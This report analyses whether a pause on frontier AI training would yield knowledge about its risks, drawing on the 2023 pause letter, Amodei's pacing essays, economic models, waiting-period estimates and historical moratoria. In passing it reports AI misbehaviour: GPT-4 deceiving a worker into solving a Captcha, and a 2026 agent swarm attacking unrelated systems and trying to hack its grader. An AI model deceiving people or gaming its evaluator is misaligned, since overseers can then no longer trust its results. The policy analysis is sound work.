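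## Would a pause on frontier AI produce knowledge about its risks?

The 2026 order took finished models away from their users. Most proposals for an AI pause would instead stop companies from training stronger models but let people keep using existing ones. The best known is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly.

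### What the six months were for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed that laboratories use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. These protocols, audited by independent experts, would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The laboratories would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and decide who is liable for harm. AI research would be "refocused" on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

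Only that last item is research, and the letter contains no question for the researchers to answer. The rest is rule-making. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the institute's staff conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped a pause would build the political will for it. They cited gain-of-function research and the Asilomar conference as precedents. In both cases, people spent most of the pause discussing risks and rules, and the most useful measurements came later or not at all.

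Almost none of the early signatories surveyed by Struckman and Kupiec (2023) had much hope of a six-month pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the two emailed 143 signatories to ask why they had signed, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. The views of 37 volunteers can't be generalized to tens of thousands of signatories, but these volunteers were among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

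No laboratory paused. Fifteen months later, the economist Joshua Gans noted that there had been no discernible pause (Gans 2024, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*). So there is no record of what researchers would have found during a six-month pause, and people still disagree about whether they would have found anything.

### Was there anything to study?

The usual objection to a pause is that the most worrying abilities belong to models nobody has built yet, so a company that stops building them has nothing to examine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument about 2023 but not about the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he recalled that he always responded to early calls for a pause by asking what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and were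 not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

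Amodei proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that building it safely is possible. These reasons do not include a claim that a pause would teach nothing, so a supporter of a full pause can accept his view of what there is to learn.

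Amodei's company sells these models, so his view of when to slow down calls for some caution. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and that new models kept coming after they endorsed pacing. That record is relevant to whether they will slow down, but it doesn't show whether the models of 2023 were worth studying.

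Researchers probably had more to study in 2023 than Amodei allows. The Future of Life Institute pointed to OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, which described a crude form of deception: a tester could prompt the model into tricking a hired worker into solving a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers' lack of understanding of their own models was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and that AI was advancing faster than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability takes years to develop, and researchers can begin it on weak models. Biologists learned a great deal about genes from bacteria, even though bacteria reveal nothing about human psychology. A six-month pause in 2023 might have produced somewhat better tools for studying models, even if it produced little knowledge of dangerous behaviour.

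### Which questions could researchers answer during a pause?

A pause on training would leave researchers with the existing models and the records of what those models have done. How much researchers could learn from these depends on the question.

| Question | Could they study it while nobody trains stronger models? |
|---|---|
| What is going on inside a model when it gives an answer? | Yes |
| Does a model deceive the people who test it? | Yes, for existing models |
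| Why did a group of agents attack systems it had no instruction to attack? | Yes, from records and repeated runs |
| How easily can people get past a model's safeguards? | Yes, for existing models |
| Will a method that controls today's models control much stronger ones? | Only in part |
| How much damage could stronger agents do? | Only by forecasting |
| Does AI harm schooling, employment or public debate? | Yes, if people go on using it widely |

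Interpretability has made the most visible progress on existing models. Researchers at Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of "features" inside its Claude models, which are patterns that correspond to ideas people recognise, and can change a model's behaviour by activating selected ones. This matters for testing deception. A model that deceives well will pass any test that looks only at its answers, so examiners would need to compare those answers with what was happening inside the model.

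Security research doesn't need a stronger model either. Using only existing models, Anthropic found in June 2026 that other models could match what the Fable jailbreak produced.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 supports both sides. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Amodei's description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" links to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Investigators can do such work while training is on hold, and repeat the agents' task under controlled conditions to see what sets off the behaviour. But if every laboratory had stopped at GPT-4, there would have been no incident to investigate, since by Amodei's account the models of that time could not have acted this way. (There would have been no attack either.)

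It is harder to study what a stronger swarm would do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that ability will rise while misalignment stays the same. Researchers can project ability from past trends, but it is much less certain whether misalignment would grow, shrink or stay the same in a model that does not exist yet.

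Other harms appear only when people use a technology in practice, as the wrongful arrests from facial recognition did. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's research, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms of general-purpose AI that are hard to assess without deployment. A pause like the one the 2023 letter asked for would not interrupt this learning, because it would leave products on the market, but an order like the one that took Fable offline does.

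### Do findings carry over to stronger models?

If lessons from today's models do not apply to their successors, much of Amodei's gold mine is of little use. In the opening example of quasi-option value (the value of being able to wait for information), going ahead at once was worth 5, and waiting for a test that catches half of the harmful cases was worth 6. Suppose researchers develop that test on current models and it has only a probability *c* of working on stronger ones. Waiting is then worth 4 + 2*c*, which beats going ahead only if *c* is above 0.5. Waiting for a safeguard that makes half of the harmful cases safe is worth 4 + 2.5*c*, which beats going ahead only if *c* is above 0.4.

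These calculations assume that a test does no harm after it stops working. If developers kept trusting it and dropped other precautions, it could be worse than having no test.

Facial recognition offers some evidence on whether findings about current AI would apply to later systems. The gaps in error rates between demographic groups that NIST measured in 2019 were still present in some algorithms in 2025, but the best algorithms' ability to recognize a turned head changed within about three years. However, this software only compares photographs, and agents that plan and act may change in ways it cannot.

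Researchers could measure how often findings carry over from older models to newer ones without training anything, as long as companies keep their older models. They would take findings made on models from 2024, write down what each implies for models from 2026, and test those predictions. If 30 of 40 held, the carry-over rate would be about 75%, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, enough to place it above one half. The study would be most informative across the jump that Amodei describes, from models that could not act as agents to models that can, because a sceptic would expect findings to fail there. Success across that jump would not guarantee success across the next, since a future model might, for example, detect a test that earlier models did not. But the study would suit a six-month pause well, and it would provide a measured rate in place of an argument about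 bacteria.

### Learning from use and learning from time

Two economic models lead to opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that harms are discovered only through use. His model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of adoption, and with probability *μ* it also causes a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so adoption by a tenth of the economy gives a 10% chance of discovery.

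If society can abandon AI after discovering harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on if no harm appears. The whole is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.)

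With *b* at 10, *d* at 50 and *δ* at 0.9, the technology is much like the one in the opening example, worth 10 if safe and −40 if harmful. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 20%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 32%. At 30%, society loses 5 on average in the first period and gains 6.3 in the second, because it continues only if the technology has proved safe. A pessimist should therefore sometimes adopt quickly to find out whether the technology is safe.

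The advice changes if adoption can't be undone. The table shows, for the same numbers, how much of the economy should adopt in the first period.

| Chance of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 15% | All | 73% |
| 20% | All | 50% |
| 30% | All | None |
| 40% | None | None |

At 20%, the expected benefit and damage in the first period cancel out. Adopting the technology in half the economy gives an even chance of discovering a harm, and leaves the other half unexposed if one appears.

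In contrast, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, however few of them use the technology. In their model AI can spread through many sectors of an economy. There is some chance that it will turn out to be disastrous, and in that case some of the sectors already using it will not be able to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. The belief *μ* that a disaster is coming falls for as long as none arrives, at the rate

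d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

where *λ* measures how soon a disaster would strike if one were coming. The share of sectors using AI does not appear in the equation. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, on the ground that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster. A technology that improves more quickly should, at least after a certain point, spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows with its abilities and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Private firms will adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage.

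Even this model gives little support for a six-month pause unless risks appear quickly. If the chance of disaster starts at 20% and a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, six months without one lowers the estimate only to 19.2%, and ten years without one lowers it to 8.4%. If a disaster would take one year on average, six months without one lowers the estimate to about 13%.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. NIST could measure in a laboratory how often software confuses two faces, but not how detectives would treat a match. A controlled trial is a middle option between laboratory testing and release to the whole market. Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, although under his own formula a small trial reveals very little. Britain's farm-scale trials, which covered a tiny share of the country's farmland, suggest that a well-designed trial can reveal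 much more than the formula predicts.

The signatories of the 2023 letter, Acemoglu among them, asked for a halt to improving AI while people kept using it. Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's covers such a pause. Both are about how fast people start using AI, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's the technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it. A halt to improvement would let the kind of learning Gans describes continue. It would also address Acemoglu and Lensman's concern by stopping the potential damage from growing while people looked for problems. But people would go without the benefits of better AI models in the meantime, and neither paper weighs that loss against the learning. They would also discover only the harms that existing AI models can cause.

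### Would a few years be enough?

Some researchers who want a much longer stop than Amodei does think a year or two would not answer the most important question, which is how to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not believe the field is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align such a system, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. They favour a worldwide halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress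 can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades of dedicated research.

Part of the gap between a year or two and several decades comes from the different standards each side sets. In September Amodei wrote about greatly reducing a risk, while Lifland, Barnett and Scher want high confidence that it is tiny. Cutting a risk from 20% to 5% would be a great reduction, but no engineer would accept a 5% chance of a bridge collapsing. Different standards don't explain all of the disagreement, because Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The rest comes from different judgements about how hard alignment is. Nobody can settle that by measuring the pace of alignment research, because there is no agreed unit of progress.

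A pause too short for researchers to solve alignment can still change the decision about whether to resume. Two years might be enough to show that a leading alignment method fails in an unexpected way, which would be knowledge about risk even if no replacement were ready. But that knowledge would not affect the decision if companies had already committed to restarting on a fixed date.

A long halt could prevent the tests needed to end it. Barnett and Scher's condition for resuming is confidence about systems much stronger than today's, and gaining that confidence would eventually require testing a method on a stronger model. The recombinant DNA moratorium likewise halted the kind of experiment that could test the hazard. AI researchers could learn some of what they need from theory and interpretability without new models. To learn the rest, they would need permission to train slightly stronger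 models under strict containment, at the risk of causing the harm they were studying.

In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause on frontier algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building AI, until security and alignment are ready for it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He also wants developers to focus on security and alignment during the pause, but a halt to training would not by itself make them do so.

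### Where would the people and the computers go?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between capability restraint, safety progress and risk evaluation. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A pause is a form of capability restraint, and it gives more time for safety progress and risk evaluation but doesn't supply the researchers to do that work.

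Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and it stops training stronger models for a year. If nobody changes jobs, the safety staff can put in an extra 100 person-years before the next model. If a quarter of the other 900 switch to safety, they add another 225. Transferring 100 of them, or 11%, would be enough to double the original gain, though newcomers would be less productive at first. The laboratory could also transfer researchers without pausing, but a pause adds time before stronger models arrive and, if it binds competitors too, weakens the commercial reason to keep everyone on capabilities work.

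The other 900 may also carry on as before and spend the year on better training methods. The first model after the pause would then be a bigger leap than the one they had put off. Safety researchers would have had an extra year to prepare, but they would face a harder problem. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it in a worse position (Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). Continued work on methods is one way that could happen, and Christiano's proposal would prevent it by covering methods as well as training runs.

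Computing power raises the same problem. A laboratory that cancels a large training run frees many chips, and their most profitable use is serving customers. Safety researchers can also use them, for example to run thousands of agents through an experiment or to examine a large model's internal workings. The 2023 signatories wanted research "refocused" on safety and asked for robust public funding for it, but proposed no minimum share of staff or chips for safety work.

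Companies seldom publish usable figures on how much of their effort goes to safety, so it is hard to tell how much more a pause could redirect. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no number. The fraction could mean staff, money or computing power, and the three could differ widely. Any figure would also depend on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could report a large shift towards safety while its staff did much the same work as before.

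According to Lifland, Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks while its other research continues. This is a small opportunity to find out whether a pause produces knowledge about risks. Anthropic could publish how many people and how much computing power it moved to safety work in those weeks, and what the researchers learned.

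## How much delay and displacement would an AI pause cause?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which a thief could use to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

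Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to avoid full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human taking part in the work or understanding it. Safety researchers can still study the new model immediately. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and an agency with the power to extend it.

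After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the paragraph about Anthropic's training delay on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they can estimate how much such a delay would matter if it is real.

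### How weeks of waiting become days of delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Using that model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods in December and use the improvements when the training run starts.

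The waiting period would cause more delay, because it would apply to each new model. The table gives Lifland's estimates for the two kinds of automation. Its estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
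|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A company that is barred from using its newest model for research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly less capable. If researchers work at speed *v* with the newest model and speed *u* with its predecessor, they lose about *w* × (1 − *u*/*v*) days of progress during a wait of *w* days.

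At present, going without AI would not delay an AI developer much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and attributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI. If that is right, going without any AI for 60 days would delay Anthropic by about 25 days. Going without only the newest model for the same period would delay it far less, by under four days if the previous model gave a speed-up of 1.6 times.

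The delay grows as AI takes over more of the research and each model improves more on the last. If the newest model allowed work at ten times the old pace and its predecessor at five times, a 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. These delays also add up from model to model, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by 126 days.

This is also the main reason the published figures differ. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model but measured the delay to a later milestone, by which time more waits had accumulated. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions, so a gap of a week or two between the estimates means little.

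### What the estimates assume

Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei has published only an early outline of a law, which would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that none of the steps qualified. The 14-day estimates also assume that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress.

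A larger uncertainty is how AI gets from automating AI research to outperforming people at everything else. The AI Futures forecasters expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they treat the step from there to matching top experts in nearly every field as more of the same research. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings are only about AI research. People who expect slower progress often think the later step depends on things AI researchers can't speed up, such as collecting data in other fields.

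ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on this step. The post adapts the AI Futures model and changes how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a result that scores well on a test has any value in practice. If AI improves at this as fast as at other research skills, it matches top experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, it does so in February 2029. That is a difference of 20 months from one assumption, about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait.

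Slower progress would not necessarily make waiting periods less effective. Successive models would differ less, so each wait would hold back a smaller improvement, but companies would go through more waits before reaching the same level of capability.

### Are the steps too small?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the slowdowns in Amodei's November essay are absurdly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the November essay.

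Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six model generations from losing control of its AI and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant these assumptions to favour Amodei, and they do, since Gould and Bostock's figure is only 37 days.

Gould and Bostock also conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. A limit on computing power might come closer. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. The company in their example uses 64%, so it would have to cut the computing power for that research by about three-quarters. They think a year is probably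 too little, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

Häggström's criticism is fair if the steps are meant to slow AI development. But Amodei presents the 14 days as a first small step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. The training delay was mainly for security and alignment work, and it appears to allow that work with little slowdown. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure the next model before training it, while dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later.

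Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well matter commercially, since a product that arrives six weeks late loses sales to rivals. But the world may gain much less than six weeks before AI becomes more dangerous.

### Displacement to rival companies

A pause by one company can delay the frontier by no more than that company's lead. If the company is two months ahead and pauses for six, a rival catches up after two months and leads for the remaining four. The pause sets the company back six months but delays the frontier by only two.

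RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used this problem to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping lowers the odds of a good outcome.

That calculation assumes that one company's stopping wouldn't change what others do. Häggström and others who favour stopping unilaterally and raising awareness hope that it would. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and Anthropic's stopping would cause such a slowdown with probability *q*, the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic stops is 0.6 + 0.35*q*. That is more than 0.8 only if *q* is above 57%. The threshold is lower if Anthropic's advantage over its rivals is smaller than the commenter supposed. If the chance of a good outcome is 65% when Anthropic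 builds the technology and 60% when others do, *q* need only be above 14%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially.

Häggström would reject the calculation because he holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. But if a rival would cause the same disaster at nearly the same time, stopping would delay it only a little, so even his principle depends partly on what rivals do.

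### Displacement to other countries

An American law would stop all American companies at once, but not Chinese companies. Critics of a pause expect China to take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

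Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap depends on the task, since GLM-5.2 trailed Fable at business documents while Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. That lead would cover a 90-day wait but not the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

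Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring the US lead over China in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and computing power becomes more useful as AI improves, because it can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers across the economy. A country with that advantage could lose a few months and make them up later.

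Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units against China's one, a much smaller lead. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. The longer the pause, the more time China has to get round the controls or build its own chips.

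Chinese companies also learn from American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways this would happen: Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (distilling means training a model on a stronger model's answers), and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

How much this would slow China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. RogerDearnaley thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, but he offers no measurements.

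Suppose, for example, that China is nine months behind and copying accounts for half its speed. If American companies stop, Chinese companies can still copy the existing models, so they may catch up in about nine months, as the critics fear. After that they would have nothing better to copy, and would take a year to make the progress they used to make in six months. A pause in the United States would therefore do more to slow China after it caught up than to stop it from catching up. To keep China from catching up as well, American companies would also have to protect the models they already have. Anthropic's work on securing its weights helps prevent theft, but any model that people can use can still be distilled.

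### Displacement to better algorithms and to internal use

A pause can also move work around inside a company, for example from large training runs to better algorithms. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the safety researcher annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period that takes this into account. After registering a new version of a model with an auditor, a company could use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Training of the next version could continue, because stopping it would let unused improvements in algorithms pile up and give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

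Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power for capabilities research would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the large training runs, because better algorithms come largely from experiments, and experiments need chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a waiting period to do more in the long run, and would ideally use both.

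If a rule forbids only the public release of a model, the company can still use it to build the next one. Capabilities would keep growing while people outside the company had less chance to see what the models could do. Anthropic's voluntary steps leave some room for this. It has paused some model launches, so from the fifteenth day its staff could be doing capabilities research with a model that nobody outside can buy.

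If a waiting period covers only a company's own staff, the company might release a model to the public during the wait, and competitors could then use it in their research before the company itself could. The wording of Amodei's proposed law would prevent this, since it would stop anyone from using the model to improve future frontier models. elifland and romeo treat this kind of broader rule as a separate option because it also affects outside users.

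### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The fear of handing China the lead rests on the claim that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that this is true only under certain conditions. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

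In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Four variables determine what each state should do:

- the capability gap, meaning how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely
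- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take

The two states end up in one of four situations, depending on these factors. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than a catastrophe, both race. In between, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. When one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other races, hoping to overtake it.

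A simplified version with invented odds shows how the severity of a catastrophe affects the choice between racing and pausing. Two equally capable states compete. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. The table gives the value to state A.

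| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| A races | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Whatever B does, A should race if *C* is below 1.5 and pause if *C* is above 7.5. Between those values, A should do what it expects B to do. With *C* at 3, for example, a pause by both is worth 0.5 to each, while a race is worth slightly less than zero.

A pause becomes easier to sustain if the loser also benefits. If a safe loss is worth 0.3, for example, the two thresholds drop to 0.75 and about 5.

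Critics who say that racing is always better therefore assume that a catastrophe would be little worse than losing the race. Few people who take extinction seriously would agree. But governments act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. They expect this to change, citing expert statements and opinion polls that show growing concern about AI.

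In their own model, states are more willing to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, so rising concern may not be enough to produce a pause. A forecast that AI will automate its own research in 2027 could make governments more afraid of losing control but also more confident that somebody will win. That confidence would favour a race, and the polls measure only the fear, which favours a pause.

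The model also assumes that a state that pauses removes the risk of catastrophe completely and can still win. This presumes that people learn how to make the technology safe during the pause. If they learn less, states have a stronger incentive to race. In the simplified version, if a pause only reduces the risk from 15% to 10%, a state should match a rival's pause only if *C* is above 5.75, rather than 1.5, and should pause alone only if *C* is above 24.5, rather than 7.5.

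## What the cases imply for the design of an AI pause

Anyone designing a pause on frontier AI can draw on about a dozen earlier stops.

| Case | What stopped | Attached study | Exit condition | Who could continue | What people learned | What ended it | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2012 | Experiments on H5N1 that spreads between mammals | None | A date, later extended | Scientists who had not joined | Mostly rules | Signatories' decision | No known move |
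| Virus funding, 2014 | New federal money for work on three kinds of virus | Yes | A new policy | Private and foreign funders, ten exempted projects | Which experiments add most risk | A review procedure | Never counted |
| Virus funding, 2025 | Federal money for work on a wider range of agents | None | New policy and guidance | Private funders | Nothing new about risk | Still in force | Not known |
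| City facial recognition bans, 2019–21 | Use by city staff | None | None in most cities | Other police forces, agencies, companies | Very little | Most still stand; New Orleans repealed its ban over crime | Neighbouring forces, intelligence centres |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Facial recognition by residents, businesses and most agencies | Task force planned | A date | Police | No known findings | The date | Not known |
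| Amazon, 2020 | Sales of facial recognition to police | None | A date, later dropped | Other suppliers | Nothing known | Open-ended since 2021 | Most police already bought elsewhere |
| New York schools, 2020 | Biometric tools | Yes, without a budget | State report, then commissioner's decision | Everyone outside schools | How existing evidence applied to schools | The report, then a ban on facial recognition | No known move |
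| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Requested only | Better evaluation or containment | Other DNA work | Most of it later, under the new rules | Agreement on precautions | One group later used a safer laboratory |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | Riskier DNA work | Residents' review | Council decision after the review | Laboratories elsewhere | Nothing new about bacteria | The review | Not known |
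| British GM crops, 1999 | Commercial planting | Yes | Trials complete, no risk to wildlife | Trial fields | Which crops harmed wildlife, and why | Findings, then the company withdrew | Already common in North America |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | Commercial growing | Yes | A date, renewed five times | Research plots | Field performance, no special harm found | Still in force | Already common in North America |
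| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Access to two AI models | None | None | Makers and users of other models | Other models found the same flaws | A repair and promises | Other models, to an unknown extent |

### How far to trust the patterns

Seven of the twelve stops had no study that reported results, and people learned little about the risk while those stops were in force. The order against Fable is a partial exception because Anthropic compared its model with its rivals' models, but it could have done that without switching anything off. The seven stops involved laboratories, police forces and two companies, so the pattern is probably not limited to one field.

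In the other five cases, studies did produce findings. In Cambridge, Britain and New York, someone had promised beforehand to wait for the study, and officials then decided much as the findings suggested. The findings had less influence in the 2014 virus pause, which was due to end once a policy was in place, and in the Swiss moratorium, which was due to end on a set date. Five cases are thin evidence that a promise to wait makes officials more likely to follow the findings. Politicians who already intend to listen may also be the ones more likely to make that promise.

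The other lessons have less evidence behind them. Only Britain and Switzerland let people continue the disputed activity outdoors under observation, and both cases involved crops. Most of the firm evidence of displacement comes from police records in Austin and San Francisco. Only one case involved AI, and it lasted 18 days.

The cases are also not a random sample. The virus pauses and city bans left long records because people fought over them, while New York, Britain and Switzerland are included because they had a study. Reporters are less likely to have covered a moratorium that everyone obeyed and then forgot. The table also lacks moratoria that officials considered and rejected, though these would make the best comparison. It is a fair guide to how a moratorium can go wrong, but the way the cases were selected makes it a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

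### The question, the money and something to observe

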